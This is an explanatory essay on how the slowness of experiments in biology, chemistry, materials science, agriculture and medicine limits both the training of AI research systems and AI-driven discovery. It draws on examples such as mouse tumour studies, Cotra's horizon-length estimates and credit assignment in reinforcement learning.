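# Feedback delays in experimental science and medicine as a limit on AI-automated discovery

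## What is an experimental feedback loop, and how can its delay limit AI?

An experimental feedback loop is the cycle in which researchers design an experiment, run it, measure the result and use what they learn to choose the next one. Most of chemistry, biology, materials science and medicine advances through such loops. One loop can take hours for some chemical reactions, a season for a field crop, and decades for a study of long-term health.

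The speed of the loop matters more now that artificial intelligence (AI) can do much of the thinking in research. AI has advanced fastest where answers are easy to check. In mathematics and program search, as Zitnik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, a computer can check a candidate solution with very little computation, often immediately, so a system can generate and score huge numbers of them. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and one result usually settles only part of the question. In *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, Coley (2026) makes the same point about chemistry, where AI has sped up the design of molecules and the bottleneck is now making and testing them. *Scaling Science* (2026) argues more generally that as hypotheses become quick to produce, the main constraint on discovery shifts to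 evaluation and physical feedback.

### One round with mice

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new compound shrinks lung tumours. One pass through the loop, called a round here, has five steps. Drug developers use a four-step version, the design-make-test-analyse cycle, which Drug Discovery News' *Building a unified design-make-test-decide approach to drug discovery* calls the core loop of their field.

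The team first designs the experiment, choosing the compound, the dose, what to compare the compound with, and what would count as success. Chemists then make the compound, which can be the slowest step because some molecules take months or years to synthesise.

The test itself requires tumours. In *Live‐cell FRET imaging‐based efficacy prediction of EGFR‐TKIs in EGFR L858R‐mutant NSCLC*, a study of two existing lung-cancer drugs, researchers injected ten million human cancer cells under the skin of each mouse, using a strain whose immune system does not reject them. They waited until the tumours averaged about 100–150 cubic millimetres, then divided the mice at random into three groups of five. For 21 days, one group swallowed salt water every day and the other two swallowed one drug each.

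Every three days during the experiment, the researchers measured each tumour with a calliper and estimated its volume as half the largest diameter times the square of the smallest. A tumour 8 millimetres long and 6 wide would have an estimated volume of 144 cubic millimetres. At the end, they killed the mice, cut out the tumours and weighed them.

Interpretation is the last step. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes the physical event, the instrument's measurement of it, the processed data, and the scientific claim, which a careless reader will confuse. In the mouse experiment, these are the tumour's growth, the calliper reading, each group's average volume curve, and the statement that the compound works against this cancer. A mistake can enter between any two of them. Once the team has its claim, it can raise the dose, alter the molecule or give up on it, and the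 next round begins.

The process is a loop because each result informs the next choice. In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues measured how much this feedback helps an AI system search for interventions that change how cells look under a microscope. A system that revised its hypotheses after each set of results made on average 53% more discoveries per cell feature than one that relied only on prior knowledge.

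### The properties of a loop

The delay of an experiment is the calendar time from starting it to having its result. For the mice, it includes the wait for tumours to grow, the 21 days of dosing and the analysis. Malina (2025), in *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*, estimates that a full experimental cycle with mice in practice takes at least two to four weeks and costs at least about a thousand dollars. Delay is different from throughput, which is the number of experiments a laboratory completes per week or year.

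An experiment takes money, animals, equipment and skilled labour, and much of this goes towards dealing with noise, the variation in results that has nothing to do with the compound. Some noise comes from measuring with callipers. If the researcher reads the 6-millimetre width above as 6.5, the estimated volume jumps from 144 to 169 cubic millimetres, because the formula squares the width. Tumours also vary from animal to animal. *Patient Derived Models to Study Head and Neck Cancer Radiation Response*, a guide to similar mouse studies, describes usually starting with 12–15 animals per group, because 10–20% of the tumours are expected either not to develop or to grow much faster or slower than average. Three more animals per group provide tissue during treatment. Testing a drug with and without radiation takes four groups, so a fairly simple experiment can use 60 to 72 mice.

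An experiment must also be valid, meaning that its result supports the conclusion people draw from it. The team could be wrong about the mice, or right about the mice and wrong about patients. Running experiments faster does not prevent either error. In 2023, researchers reported that the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, had made dozens of new materials within days. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts that outside researchers then questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and that the journal paper needed a correction.

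The last factor is serial depth, the number of rounds that must run in sequence because each depends on the result of the one before. If the compound shrinks tumours but the mice lose weight, the team cannot sensibly plan a gentler version until it has seen the weight loss. Malina gives a more ordinary example, a cell culture that fails to grow. The medium may be bad, or someone may have added an ingredient at the wrong time. Finding out often takes several rounds, each of which lasts days and rules out a single cause. A programmer with a similarly puzzling bug can start testing explanations within minutes.

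### Why a thousand experiments take as long as one

Serial depth and delay together give a rough rule for how long a project takes:

total time ≈ number of serial rounds × delay per round

A hypothetical mouse project with five serial rounds of six weeks each lasts thirty weeks. If the team tests one compound per round, it will have tested five by the end. If the rounds differ in length, the project's duration is the sum of their delays.

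If the team had an animal house large enough to test 1,000 compounds at once, its throughput would rise a thousandfold, and it would test 5,000 compounds over five rounds. But the tumours would take just as long to respond, so the first result would still arrive after six weeks and the five rounds would still take thirty weeks. The larger experiment might teach the team enough to drop one of the later rounds, which would save six weeks.

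The rule assumes that the laboratory has room for everything a round requires. If it can hold only 100 compounds at a time, a round of 1,000 needs ten batches and takes sixty weeks, so throughput is the problem to fix. Adding room helps only until the whole round fits at once.

*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) tests AI systems under this kind of delay. Each system manages four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year and tries to find the most profitable way to grow a crop. A crop occupies its compartment for 180 days, plus two for cleaning, so the system can finish about eight crops in the year, in two waves of four. Some measurements arrive while a crop is growing, but its profit is known only at the end. In practice, the system can learn from completed crops only once, between the two waves. With 4,000 compartments, it could finish about 8,000 crops but would still have only one opportunity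 to apply what it learned from completed crops.

Suppose the mouse team also spends two weeks per round on planning and interpretation, on top of the six weeks in the laboratory, so that five rounds take forty weeks. An AI that did all the planning and interpretation instantly would cut the project to thirty weeks. Any further reduction would require fewer rounds or less laboratory time per round. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) proposes an automated laboratory with one component for each purpose. The first chooses more informative experiments, so that the laboratory reaches its target in fewer rounds. The second predicts expensive measurements from cheap ones and orders the expensive measurement only when the prediction is too uncertain.

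### How a model learns from results

So far the AI has been a finished researcher. Somebody has to train it first, and training can depend on experiments too.

A modern AI model turns an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly updating these weights to improve the model's performance. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky calls training a massive amount of trial and error. For example, a speech-recognition model guesses the words in a recording and then receives the correct ones. After millions of such guesses, it transcribes reliably.

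Research problems seldom come with known answers. Reinforcement learning can train a model without them by scoring its attempts. Each attempt receives a number, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward attempts more likely. The procedure that produces the score is called the verifier, and it can be a short computer program, a laboratory assay, another model or a clinical trial.

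*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) describes a verifier that is about as simple as possible. Software generates a small artificial world with a hidden fact, such as which part of a circuit has failed. The model runs simulated experiments on a limited budget and commits to an answer, and the verifier returns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a related study on laboratory-style tasks, reinforcement learning raised a small model's success rate from 22% to 72% on worlds it had not seen in training. This result came from a single training run, and a simpler training method produced much smaller gains on the main set of tasks (from 9% to 15%). The model could practise a great deal because simulated experiments take only computer time.

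Periodic Labs, a company that builds automated laboratories, wants to use real experiments as the verifier. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* quotes its slogan, "nature is our RL environment", where RL stands for reinforcement learning. Real experiments have the great advantage of testing the actual world, but they are much harder to use as verifiers than programs are. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) stresses that physical verification is slow and partial and itself needs interpretation.

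Trainers can use real experiments without waiting for new ones by scoring a model's predictions against held-out results, which are results of completed experiments that they hide from the model. For example, if a laboratory has tumour measurements from last year's mouse studies, which took weeks to run, trainers can show a model the compounds and doses, ask which ones shrank the tumours, and mark the answers in a fraction of a second. This method works only if the model has not already seen the results in its training data.

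### The training limit and the discovery limit

Slow experiments could hold AI back in two ways, and arguments about the subject often slide from one to the other.

Feedback delays can limit training because an AI may need a great many experimental results before it becomes a good researcher. Imagine that a model needs 10,000 scored attempts at choosing a cancer compound, and that each score requires a new six-week study with 15 mice. Training would take more than 1,100 years if the attempts ran one at a time, or a little over a year if they ran in ten batches of 1,000. Either way, it would use 150,000 mice. The real requirement could be far smaller, particularly if old results or simulations can supply most of the practice. Karnofsky raises the general worry in a discussion of the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 framework for forecasting AI. The framework's "effective horizon length" is how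 much experience a model must process to tell whether a small change to it helped or hurt. Karnofsky notes that, in addition to supplying computing power, someone must arrange for the model to get a huge number of tries at the key task, which may be prohibitively difficult.

People face a similar problem. Malina cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that experts develop sound intuitions when feedback is fast and clear, and unsound ones when it is slow and noisy.

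The discovery limit would remain even if training had gone perfectly. An AI that designs experiments better than any living scientist must still wait while the mice receive its chosen compound for three weeks, if its next decision depends on the outcome. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what very capable AI could achieve, Dario Amodei (2024), the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that experiments have a certain "latency" and that researchers must repeat them some "irreducible" number of times to learn what logic alone cannot tell them. These are the delay and the serial rounds in the rule above.

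Easing the training limit does not necessarily ease the discovery limit. If a model could learn everything about how to do cancer research from old records, training it would require no new mouse studies, but each new study would still take as long as before. Better training could still speed up discovery if the model needed fewer rounds of experiments to reach the same result.

People have sharply different intuitions about how much slow experiments hold AI back, in training and afterwards, and how far old data, simulation, automation, parallel experiments and early measurements can shorten the wait. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* argues that "Superintelligence cannot speedrun time", because cells divide at their own pace and nobody can train a model on measurements that haven't been made. The article also reports, skeptically, the opposing view that a sufficiently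 capable AI will design better experiments, need fewer measurements and simulate the ones it cannot make. Amodei expects such AI to fit the next 50–100 years of biological progress into 5–10 years, though not a century into a single year. Both sides accept that a mouse tumour takes weeks to respond, but they disagree about how many such waits a discovery needs and how many can run in parallel.

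## How long do experiments take, and how much of the wait is fixed by nature?

A laboratory can grow a dish of bacteria overnight, but one metal specimen at Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS) took about 40 years to break under heat and load, a record that NIMS (2015) describes in *NIMS Issues New Data Sheets*. How far an AI could shorten such delays depends on what the researchers are waiting for.

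Every delay includes the time the process itself takes, such as cells dividing or metal stretching. Handling adds time because someone has to ship the samples, wait for a free instrument and repeat whatever went wrong. Institutions can add more through contracts, permits, ethics reviews and regulators' decisions. In the mouse experiment described earlier, the growth of the tumours and the 21 days of dosing are process time. A late delivery of mice would add handling time, and a wait for ethics approval would add institutional time. Nature fixes only the process time, and researchers can sometimes shorten even that by choosing a faster process.

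### One protein, day by day

Suppose a team wants a better version of an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. Design can be quick. *Toward Accelerating DMT Cycle with AI* (Ryu) mentions a protein whose sequence took 10 minutes to design. The team then orders DNA that encodes the new enzyme and waits for it to arrive. *Enabling high-throughput enzyme discovery and engineering with a low-cost, robot-assisted pipeline* (Norton-Baker et al., 2024) reports how long the next steps take when a small robot helps make 96 enzymes at once.

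- Days 1 and 2: The team puts the DNA into bacteria and lets them multiply until the culture is full.
- Days 3 and 4: The bacteria grow in a second, cooler culture and produce the enzyme.
- Day 5: The team breaks the cells open and purifies the enzyme, which takes about five short visits to the robot.

Once the enzyme is ready, the test can be short. In *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (2025), Singh, Lane and colleagues let one of their enzymes react for an hour before they measured the product.

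The first four days need less than an hour of set-up, so a faster robot or a harder-working student would save almost no time. Other laboratories have avoided much of this wait, so biology does not fix all of it. The protocol in *De novo design of phospho-tyrosine peptide binders* needs only two overnight growths. Rapp, Bremer and Romero (2024), in *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape*, used no living cells. They added DNA to a bacterial extract that still contains the machinery for making proteins, and within three hours had enough enzyme to test. Their whole round took nine hours, including an hour to assemble the gene, an hour to copy it and three hours to measure how much heat the enzyme could stand. However, extracts can give low yields and badly folded proteins, as Singh and colleagues point out.

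At nine hours each, 20 rounds take 180 hours, or seven and a half days, but Rapp and colleagues needed just under six months. A shipping problem stopped the work for two and a half of those months, and broken robots, other downtime and restocking chemicals took up much of the rest. The experiments took only about 4% of the total time. Even so, the team estimates that people using standard methods would have taken 6–12 months, and that its own system could finish in two months with better planning.

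Singh and colleagues used living bacteria, and each week-long round included at least three overnight growths. They completed four rounds in four weeks, with almost no delay between rounds. Only a faster process or fewer rounds would have saved much time, whereas better logistics could have saved months in the nine-hour system.

For small-molecule drugs, the slow step is instead making the compound. Ryu, drawing on figures from AstraZeneca and other companies, gives a typical round as 2 days to design the compound, 21 days to make it and 10 days to test it. If an AI made the design step instant, a round would take 31 days instead of 33. Most of the time that could be saved is in the three weeks of synthesis, purification and quality checks.

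### From one night to forty years

The rate of cell division sets the pace of much of biology. *Breaking the Speed Limits of Biology*, an essay by Kan on an investor's blog, gives doubling times of 20 minutes for the bacterium *E. coli* in ideal conditions, 90 minutes for yeast and 12–24 hours for mammalian cells. Growing one cell into about 17 million takes 24 doublings, or 8 hours for *E. coli*, a day and a half for yeast and 12–24 days for mammalian cells.

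Experiments on whole animals take longer. In a lifespan protocol published by the Jackson Laboratory, a US centre for mouse research, three sites start each test diet at an agreed age, which has varied from 4 to 16 months, and are still weighing the mice at 24 months. Studies in medicine and ecology take longer still. The health-data company IQVIA reports in *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) that the median duration of a drug's clinical development was 10 years in 2025. A grassland experiment described in *Unexpected reversal of C3 versus C4 grass response to elevated CO2* (Reich, Hobbie and colleagues, 2018) ran for 20 years.

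| Experiment or step | Typical delay | Main thing researchers wait for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing one *E. coli* cell into 17 million | 8 hours | Cell division | Calculated from Kan |
| Reading the sequence of a small ring of DNA | Overnight | A commercial service | Malina |
| One round of automated enzyme engineering | 9 hours to 7 days | Protein production | Rapp and colleagues; Singh and colleagues |
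| Growing one mammalian cell into 17 million | 12–24 days | Cell division | Calculated from Kan |
| A mouse experiment | At least 2–4 weeks | The animals' response | Malina |
| One round of small-molecule drug design | About 33 days | Synthesis | Ryu |
| Charging and discharging a battery 1,000 times, at four hours a cycle | 5½ months | Repeated use | Arithmetic |
| A field crop with one season a year | 1 year between rounds | The calendar | Arithmetic |
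| A mouse lifespan study | More than 2 years from birth | Ageing | Jackson Laboratory |
| Clinical development of a drug | 10 years (median) | Enrolment, follow-up and gaps between trials | IQVIA |
| A long-term grassland experiment | 20 years | Slow change in plants and soil | Reich and colleagues |
| A test of metal under heat and load | 11 years as standard, 40 at the longest | Slow stretching | NIMS |

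Comparisons of experimental speed can confuse throughput with delay. According to Singh and colleagues, the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory whose claims outside researchers later questioned, reported 41 new compounds in 17 days. That averages one every ten hours, but a single sample may take much longer if the laboratory works on several at once.

### Which waits could money, robots or intelligence shorten?

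Handling is the easiest part to shorten. Malina complains that a price quote from a contract laboratory can take days and that locating samples often takes several emails, delays that have nothing to do with biology. One company already sequences DNA overnight for $15 a sample, and Malina thinks competition on speed could make such service normal. Robots can work through the night, and an AI could order chemicals before they run out.

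Sometimes a team can skip a step. Protein designers usually copy each new gene in bacteria and check its sequence before they use it. The pipeline in *Accelerating protein design by scaling experimental characterization* omits this, and when the researchers sequenced 929 of the resulting samples, only a small fraction of the reactions contained the wrong DNA. Singh and colleagues stopped checking every variant during a campaign after finding that about 95% of a sample were correct. In a search through hundreds of variants, a few mislabelled ones do less harm than a pause in every round, though skipping such checks would be reckless for a drug about to go into patients.

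Institutional delays depend on rules and staffing, so governments can shorten them, but laboratory robots can do little. After China reformed its drug regulation, the median review time for new drugs from abroad fell from 532 days in 2010–2017 to 427 days in 2018–2025, according to *Regulatory reforms and the impact on overseas new drug accessibility in China*. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's median review took 11.7 months in 2024, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*. An instant decision would therefore save about a year, which is useful but small compared with ten years of clinical development.

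Faster regulatory routes have not clearly shortened the time it takes a new drug to reach patients. AJMC's *Drug Development-to-Reimbursement Timelines Show Little Progress Over a Decade* (2026) describes a study of drugs approved between 2014 and 2024. Among the most recent US approvals, drugs on expedited routes took a median of 9.35 years from the first human test to insurance coverage, and drugs on the standard route took 9.22. The two groups may treat different diseases, so this doesn't show that the expedited routes are useless. But it suggests that most of the time is spent outside regulatory review, chiefly on trials, where recruitment and follow-up involve all three kinds of delay.

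Process time is the hardest to reduce, and the best method is often to use a faster organism. Harvard Magazine's *Harnessing Evolution* (2016) describes a system for evolving genes inside a virus that copies itself every 10 minutes. The system completes a thousand rounds of evolution in six weeks, after which scientists can move the improved gene into a plant or another organism. This works for genes that function in the virus's bacterial host. Researchers have no equivalent shortcut for studying how a whole mouse ages, although they can look for early signs of the answer.

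Nearly all the time in NIMS's metal tests is process time. Metal under a constant load at high temperature slowly stretches, or creeps, until it breaks. NIMS aims to find the load that would break each alloy after 100,000 hours, about 11.4 years. The stress limits for metal in power stations and chemical plants depend on that number (NIMS, *Creep Data Unit*). The staff mostly leave the tests alone. According to NIMS (2024), they record every power cut and earthquake during a test, and the machines still have their original frames from the 1960s, with newer furnaces.

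More money has let NIMS run many more tests. By 2015 it was testing 68 metals, and one volume of its results covered 3,378 years of cumulative testing. But extra machines could not have shown in 1980 how a specimen loaded in 1970 would behave in 2010. Engineers can break specimens sooner by raising the temperature or the load, but this helps only if they can work out from the result what would happen under normal conditions.

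### Fields and seasons

In farm experiments, researchers also can't choose when a round begins. If a crop has one growing season a year, a team that needs the results of each harvest to plan the next planting gets ten rounds in ten years. Some breeders get a second season each year by sending seed to the other hemisphere.

Weather also limits what researchers can learn from each season. If a farm has a dry summer, doubling the number of plots there will not show how the crop does in a wet one. Planting at many sites helps because their weather will differ, but it still doesn't show what happens after three dry years in a row.

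Breeders can speed up the part of their work that happens indoors. To create a new wheat variety, a breeder might cross two plants and then let the descendants fertilise themselves for six generations. Each generation halves the share of genes for which a plant carries two different versions, so after six, only about 1 in 64 of the originally mixed genes is still mixed and the plants breed almost true. Growers can get two or three generations a year of wheat, barley, chickpea or canola in an ordinary glasshouse, and four to six with about 22 hours of light a day.

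*Speed breeding in growth chambers and glasshouses for crop breeding* (2018) describes a method, called speed breeding, that can combine longer daily light with early seed harvest. It suits some crops that flower in long days or regardless of day length. For the wheat breeder, it would cut the time for six generations from two or three years to between one and one and a half. If the new variety then needs three seasons of field trials, the whole programme shrinks from five or six years to a little over four, with the trials taking up most of that time.

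Long ecological experiments have a stronger reason to be slow, because their results can change over time. The grassland experiment that Reich and colleagues ran in Minnesota tested the well-established prediction that rising carbon dioxide should help C3 plants much more than C4 plants. Most plants, including wheat, use C3 photosynthesis, which loses some of the carbon dioxide they capture. C4 plants, such as maize, avoid most of this loss by concentrating the gas inside their leaves, so they have less to gain.

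The researchers planted 88 plots with C3 or C4 grasses, raised the carbon dioxide level over half of them by 180 parts per million, and weighed samples of the plants late in every growing season. The prediction held for the first 12 years, when the extra carbon dioxide increased the total mass of the C3 grasses by 20% and that of the C4 grasses by 1%. Over the next 8 years, it reduced the mass of the C3 grasses by 2% and increased that of the C4 grasses by 24%.

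Most earlier evidence had come from plants grown in pots for less than a year or from field studies of three years or less. In a longer study elsewhere, which combined extra carbon dioxide with warming, C4 grasses had been ahead after three years and C3 grasses after six, so the result depended heavily on when the study stopped. In Minnesota, an experiment that ended after a decade would have confirmed the standard view, and using a thousand plots would only have made people more confident in it.

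A quick measurement would probably have missed the change too. The team measured leaf photosynthesis in 16 of the 20 years and found no reversal. The supply of nitrogen in the soil was a better clue. Extra carbon dioxide at first increased that supply in the C3 plots and later reduced it, while the opposite happened in the C4 plots.

Wolf and Ziska argued that the soil and the particular species could explain the reversal. *Response to comment on "Unexpected reversal of C3 versus C4 grass response"* (2018) agreed that this fitted the researchers' own interpretation, but denied that it made the result irrelevant to the standard view. One site with eight grass species can't show what grasslands do everywhere, but it does show that a forecast can look right for 12 years and then fail. The researchers do not know why the soil nitrogen changed as it did. If they test an explanation on newly planted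 plots, they may have to wait another decade to see whether the reversal happens again.

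## Does training an AI for slow research require equally slow feedback?

An AI that learned ecology only from experiments like the Minnesota grassland study would wait up to 20 years for each full result. Whether training has to be that slow depends on how much experience a model needs before its trainers can tell a better version from a worse one. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, traces this idea to Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Cotra uses TAI, or transformative AI, to mean AI that could speed up economic growth about tenfold, perhaps by automating the hardest parts of science.

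### Cotra's formula

Cotra estimates the number of arithmetic operations it would take to train such a model:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the amount of processing that corresponds to one second of human thought or reading.
- H is the effective horizon length, the experience it takes on average to tell whether a small change to the model helped or hurt, in subjective seconds.
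- P is the number of parameters, another name for the model's weights.
- K and α are constants that convert P into the number of samples the model needs, where each sample is one horizon long.

A model trained to predict the next word gets feedback on each prediction immediately, so its horizon can be as short as one word. The horizon grows if rewards are rare or noisy, if chance plays a large part, or if the model has to process a lot of experience before an action's consequences appear.

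Cotra works out the cost of training a model to pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. People need hours of play to get good at a game, so she sets H at one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. She assumes that the model needs to be larger than a bee's brain but can be smaller than a mouse's, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ operations per subjective second. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the total is:

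10¹¹ × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

Cotra estimates the cost at about $200 million. (Her report prints 10¹¹ inside the final bracket, which would give about 4 × 10²⁶, but using the 3 billion parameters instead gives the answer she states.) The number of samples, K × P^α, is about 65 billion, each an hour of play.

Research ability may need a far longer horizon. Cotra notes that people reach professional level at the strategy games StarCraft and DOTA in a few years, while AlphaStar, an AI that plays StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, and OpenAI's DOTA system trained on 7,000. She argues that an automated scientist could not practice that much in every new field, so it would have to learn about as efficiently as a person. Cotra doubts that programmers can write a training method that efficient by hand, so she expects them to train the ability to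 learn instead, an approach known as meta-learning.

Animals acquired their ability to learn through natural selection, over generations that lasted months or years. Cotra therefore suggests, as a naive starting point, that it could take months or years of subjective experience to find out which of two similar models is the better learner. She calls H her biggest source of uncertainty and considers everything from one second to several years plausible. Her estimates for transformative AI use three ranges, all in subjective time:

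| Horizon | Range of H | Median H | Median training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | About 10³¹ operations |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | About 3 × 10³⁴ operations |
| Long | 8.8 hours to 32 years | 1 year | About 10³⁸ operations |

The medians come from wide probability distributions, so they do not rise exactly in proportion to H. For comparison, training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's report. Karnofsky notes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that technical reviewers found the treatment of task length the most contentious part of the analysis.

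### A six-month wait takes almost no computation

H counts only the time a model spends processing, not the time it spends waiting. If a model thinks for an hour about the design of a cell experiment and the cells then incubate for six months, the model doesn't need to run during the incubation. The wait delays the result by six months but adds almost no training compute. Cotra herself notes that a model might act only at the start of a task, after which the consequences unfold without it.

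Thinking, by contrast, can take much less calendar time than subjective time, because computers can run a model faster than human speed. Cotra imagines a model spending a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel in perhaps a few hours of real time. Faster computers don't speed up the cells. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), a study of automated research, separates thinking from waiting for results by measuring a project's length in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. Clock time would also have included the time the scoring program takes to run.

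The wait still matters, because it limits how often a model can learn from its own latest attempts. In the earlier example, a model needs 10,000 scored attempts, in ten batches of 1,000. If each experiment lasts six months, the batches take five years. If the model thinks for one subjective hour about each design, it thinks for 10,000 hours in total, far less than the 65 billion hours in the video-game example. But the trainers can update the model on fresh results only ten times. It produces the first 1,000 designs with no feedback from the laboratory and the last 1,000 after only nine updates.

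Reinforcement learning normally involves far more updates. *R-Horizon* (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems for 1,680 steps. If each step had needed a new six-month experiment, the run would have taken 840 years. The trainers in the laboratory example could make many small adjustments from each batch of results, but the same version of the model would have chosen every experiment in a batch. They could also run all 10,000 experiments at once and finish in six months, with a single update. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how much the model can learn from one large batch, which the later section on parallel experiments discusses.

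### How training could use shorter horizons

The number of samples is an even bigger obstacle than the wait. No laboratory can run 65 billion six-month experiments, so nobody could train research ability this way if it required that many. Cotra gives several reasons why most of the training could use much shorter tasks.

People can judge a plan before they know how it turns out. An experienced biologist can see at once that an experiment lacks a control group, and trainers can reward a model for avoiding the mistake. Cotra compares this to small children, who brush their teeth for an adult's approval long before it makes any difference to their health. Models can also imitate records of what experts did. If a small model learns to predict the experts' opinions, it can score far more attempts than the experts could. For research, though, the feedback is only as good as the experts' judgment.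 Before the Minnesota results, many ecologists would have rewarded a model for predicting that extra carbon dioxide would keep favouring C3 grasses.

Trainers can also break long tasks into short ones. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that has practised writing a good next sentence, which can write a whole essay by repeating this step, without ever practising on whole essays. Cotra describes a more powerful version, in which the model chains together many short steps of reasoning to reach a better answer than it could give immediately. Trainers then teach it to produce that answer directly. This is essentially how DeepMind trained AlphaZero, its system for playing board games. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument about people, using the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who spent twenty years building Facebook. He did it in stages such as programming the website, raising money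 and hiring, and never had to practise twenty-year projects.

Some skills may carry over from short tasks to long ones without extra practice. Cotra expects that a large enough model trained on sums of one digit, two digits and so on would eventually learn the rules of arithmetic, and could then do sums much longer than any it had seen.

Finally, the parts of a task that do take a long time may be easy to learn. Cotra imagines a simulated body that must learn to control many muscles and then discover that it earns a reward by going left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move takes a huge amount of practice, but each attempt is short. Learning which way to go takes long attempts, but only a few of them. If N samples have a horizon of one step and M samples have a horizon of 10,000, the average is:

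effective horizon = (N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

With a million short samples and 100 long ones, the effective horizon is about two steps. Something similar may have happened in DOTA, where a game takes about 20 minutes but OpenAI's system played strongly with a horizon of only about 2 minutes, largely because its excellent fast combat made up for mediocre strategy. Scientists are less able to compensate like this, since excellent technique won't make a trial of the wrong drug succeed.

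The average horizon is also a poor guide to how long training will take. If the 100 long samples were six-month experiments, the trainers would have to wait at least six months for them, even if the average horizon was short.

The answer then depends on how many long samples a model needs, and it is very sensitive to the assumptions. In one of Cotra's calculations, skills fall into ten timescales, from one second to a billion seconds. A fixed share of the samples goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of the remainder goes to the next, and so on. The average horizon is about 15 minutes if that share is 80% and about 4.4 years if it is 20%. Cotra was initially inclined to think that long horizons would dominate, but she finished her investigation very uncertain.

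### Which decision deserves the credit?

Even when a result arrives, a model may struggle to learn from it. Suppose an AI runs the five-round mouse project described earlier, makes 60 decisions about compounds, doses and comparisons, and after thirty weeks finds out only that the project failed. Perhaps one bad choice in the second round ruined it and the other 59 decisions were sound. The model would have to work out which decisions deserve the credit or blame, a problem researchers call "credit assignment".

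A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, largely ignores the problem. As Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, explain, the model attempts the same task several times, and every step in an attempt receives the same credit:

credit = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, and a success earns 1 and a failure 0, then every step of the successful attempts gets about +1.7 and every step of the failed ones about −0.6. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment in language models, that one wrong action early in a task therefore brings the same penalty on dozens of correct actions after it. With enough attempts, training can still distinguish good steps from bad ones, because good steps appear more often in successes, and running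 that many attempts is practical when each takes minutes.

Learning is even noisier when success is rare. If a project needs ten correct decisions and the model gets each one right half the time, a laboratory that ran 1,000 such projects at once would expect only about one to succeed. The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, since every reward equals the average. *h1* (2025) proves that in a simplified model of such chains of decisions, training on the final outcome alone requires batches that grow exponentially with the number of steps. Training on short chains first and gradually lengthening them avoids this, and in the same simplified model it works as well as scoring every step.

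Trainers have several ways to get more out of each result. They can train a second model to estimate the final reward from an unfinished attempt. If the estimated chance of success falls from 60% to 20% when the AI picks a certain dose, trainers can attribute the drop to that choice. Tan and colleagues note that such estimates can be badly biased when tasks are long and rewards are rare. Scoring individual steps gives more direct feedback, but it often relies on expensive human judgments.

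Tan and colleagues propose a method that needs fewer resources. They show the model a successful outcome and calculate how likely it would have been to take each action if it had known that outcome. Actions that look more likely in hindsight get more credit. Compared with the standard method, this raised a model's success rate from 66.1% to 73.8% on simulated online shopping and from 77.6% to 91.4% on simulated household tasks.

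Training a model on stored attempts avoids the wait for new ones, but the records can mislead it about which actions helped. A technician might give nutrient A to cell cultures that look healthy and nutrient B to those that look sick, without recording how they looked. If all the cultures survive, the record can't show whether A is better or worse than B. Zhang gives a similar mathematical example in which no method could tell from the record whether an action had helped or hurt. In software, trainers can often restore the exact earlier state and try the other action. Researchers can't do this with a mouse that has already had its dose, so they have to assign treatments at random, which requires a new experiment unless the old one was randomized.

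These methods reduce the number of results a model needs, but the first results arrive no sooner. Someone still has to train or check the estimates against finished experiments. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn that a model can score well in both training and evaluation but still fail to complete the task if trainers and evaluators share the same mistaken idea of what progress looks like halfway through.

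### Experiments with longer tasks

In recent studies, training on short tasks carried over only partly to longer ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small model learned four-step tasks perfectly but solved only 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step ones. Training directly on the longer tasks changed this result. In *R-Horizon*, reinforcement learning improved a model's score by 36.6% on single competition problems, but by only 9.1% when it had to solve two linked problems. Cotra's arithmetic example may therefore be too optimistic for small models, though much larger ones may do better.

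Practising only on long tasks doesn't work well either. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained AI agents to use websites with limits of 5, 10 or 20 actions. Agents with the 20-action limit learned more slowly because of noisy credit assignment, but they eventually did best on complicated sites that required exploration. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a long fixed limit helped on one set of tasks but hurt performance and made training unstable on another.

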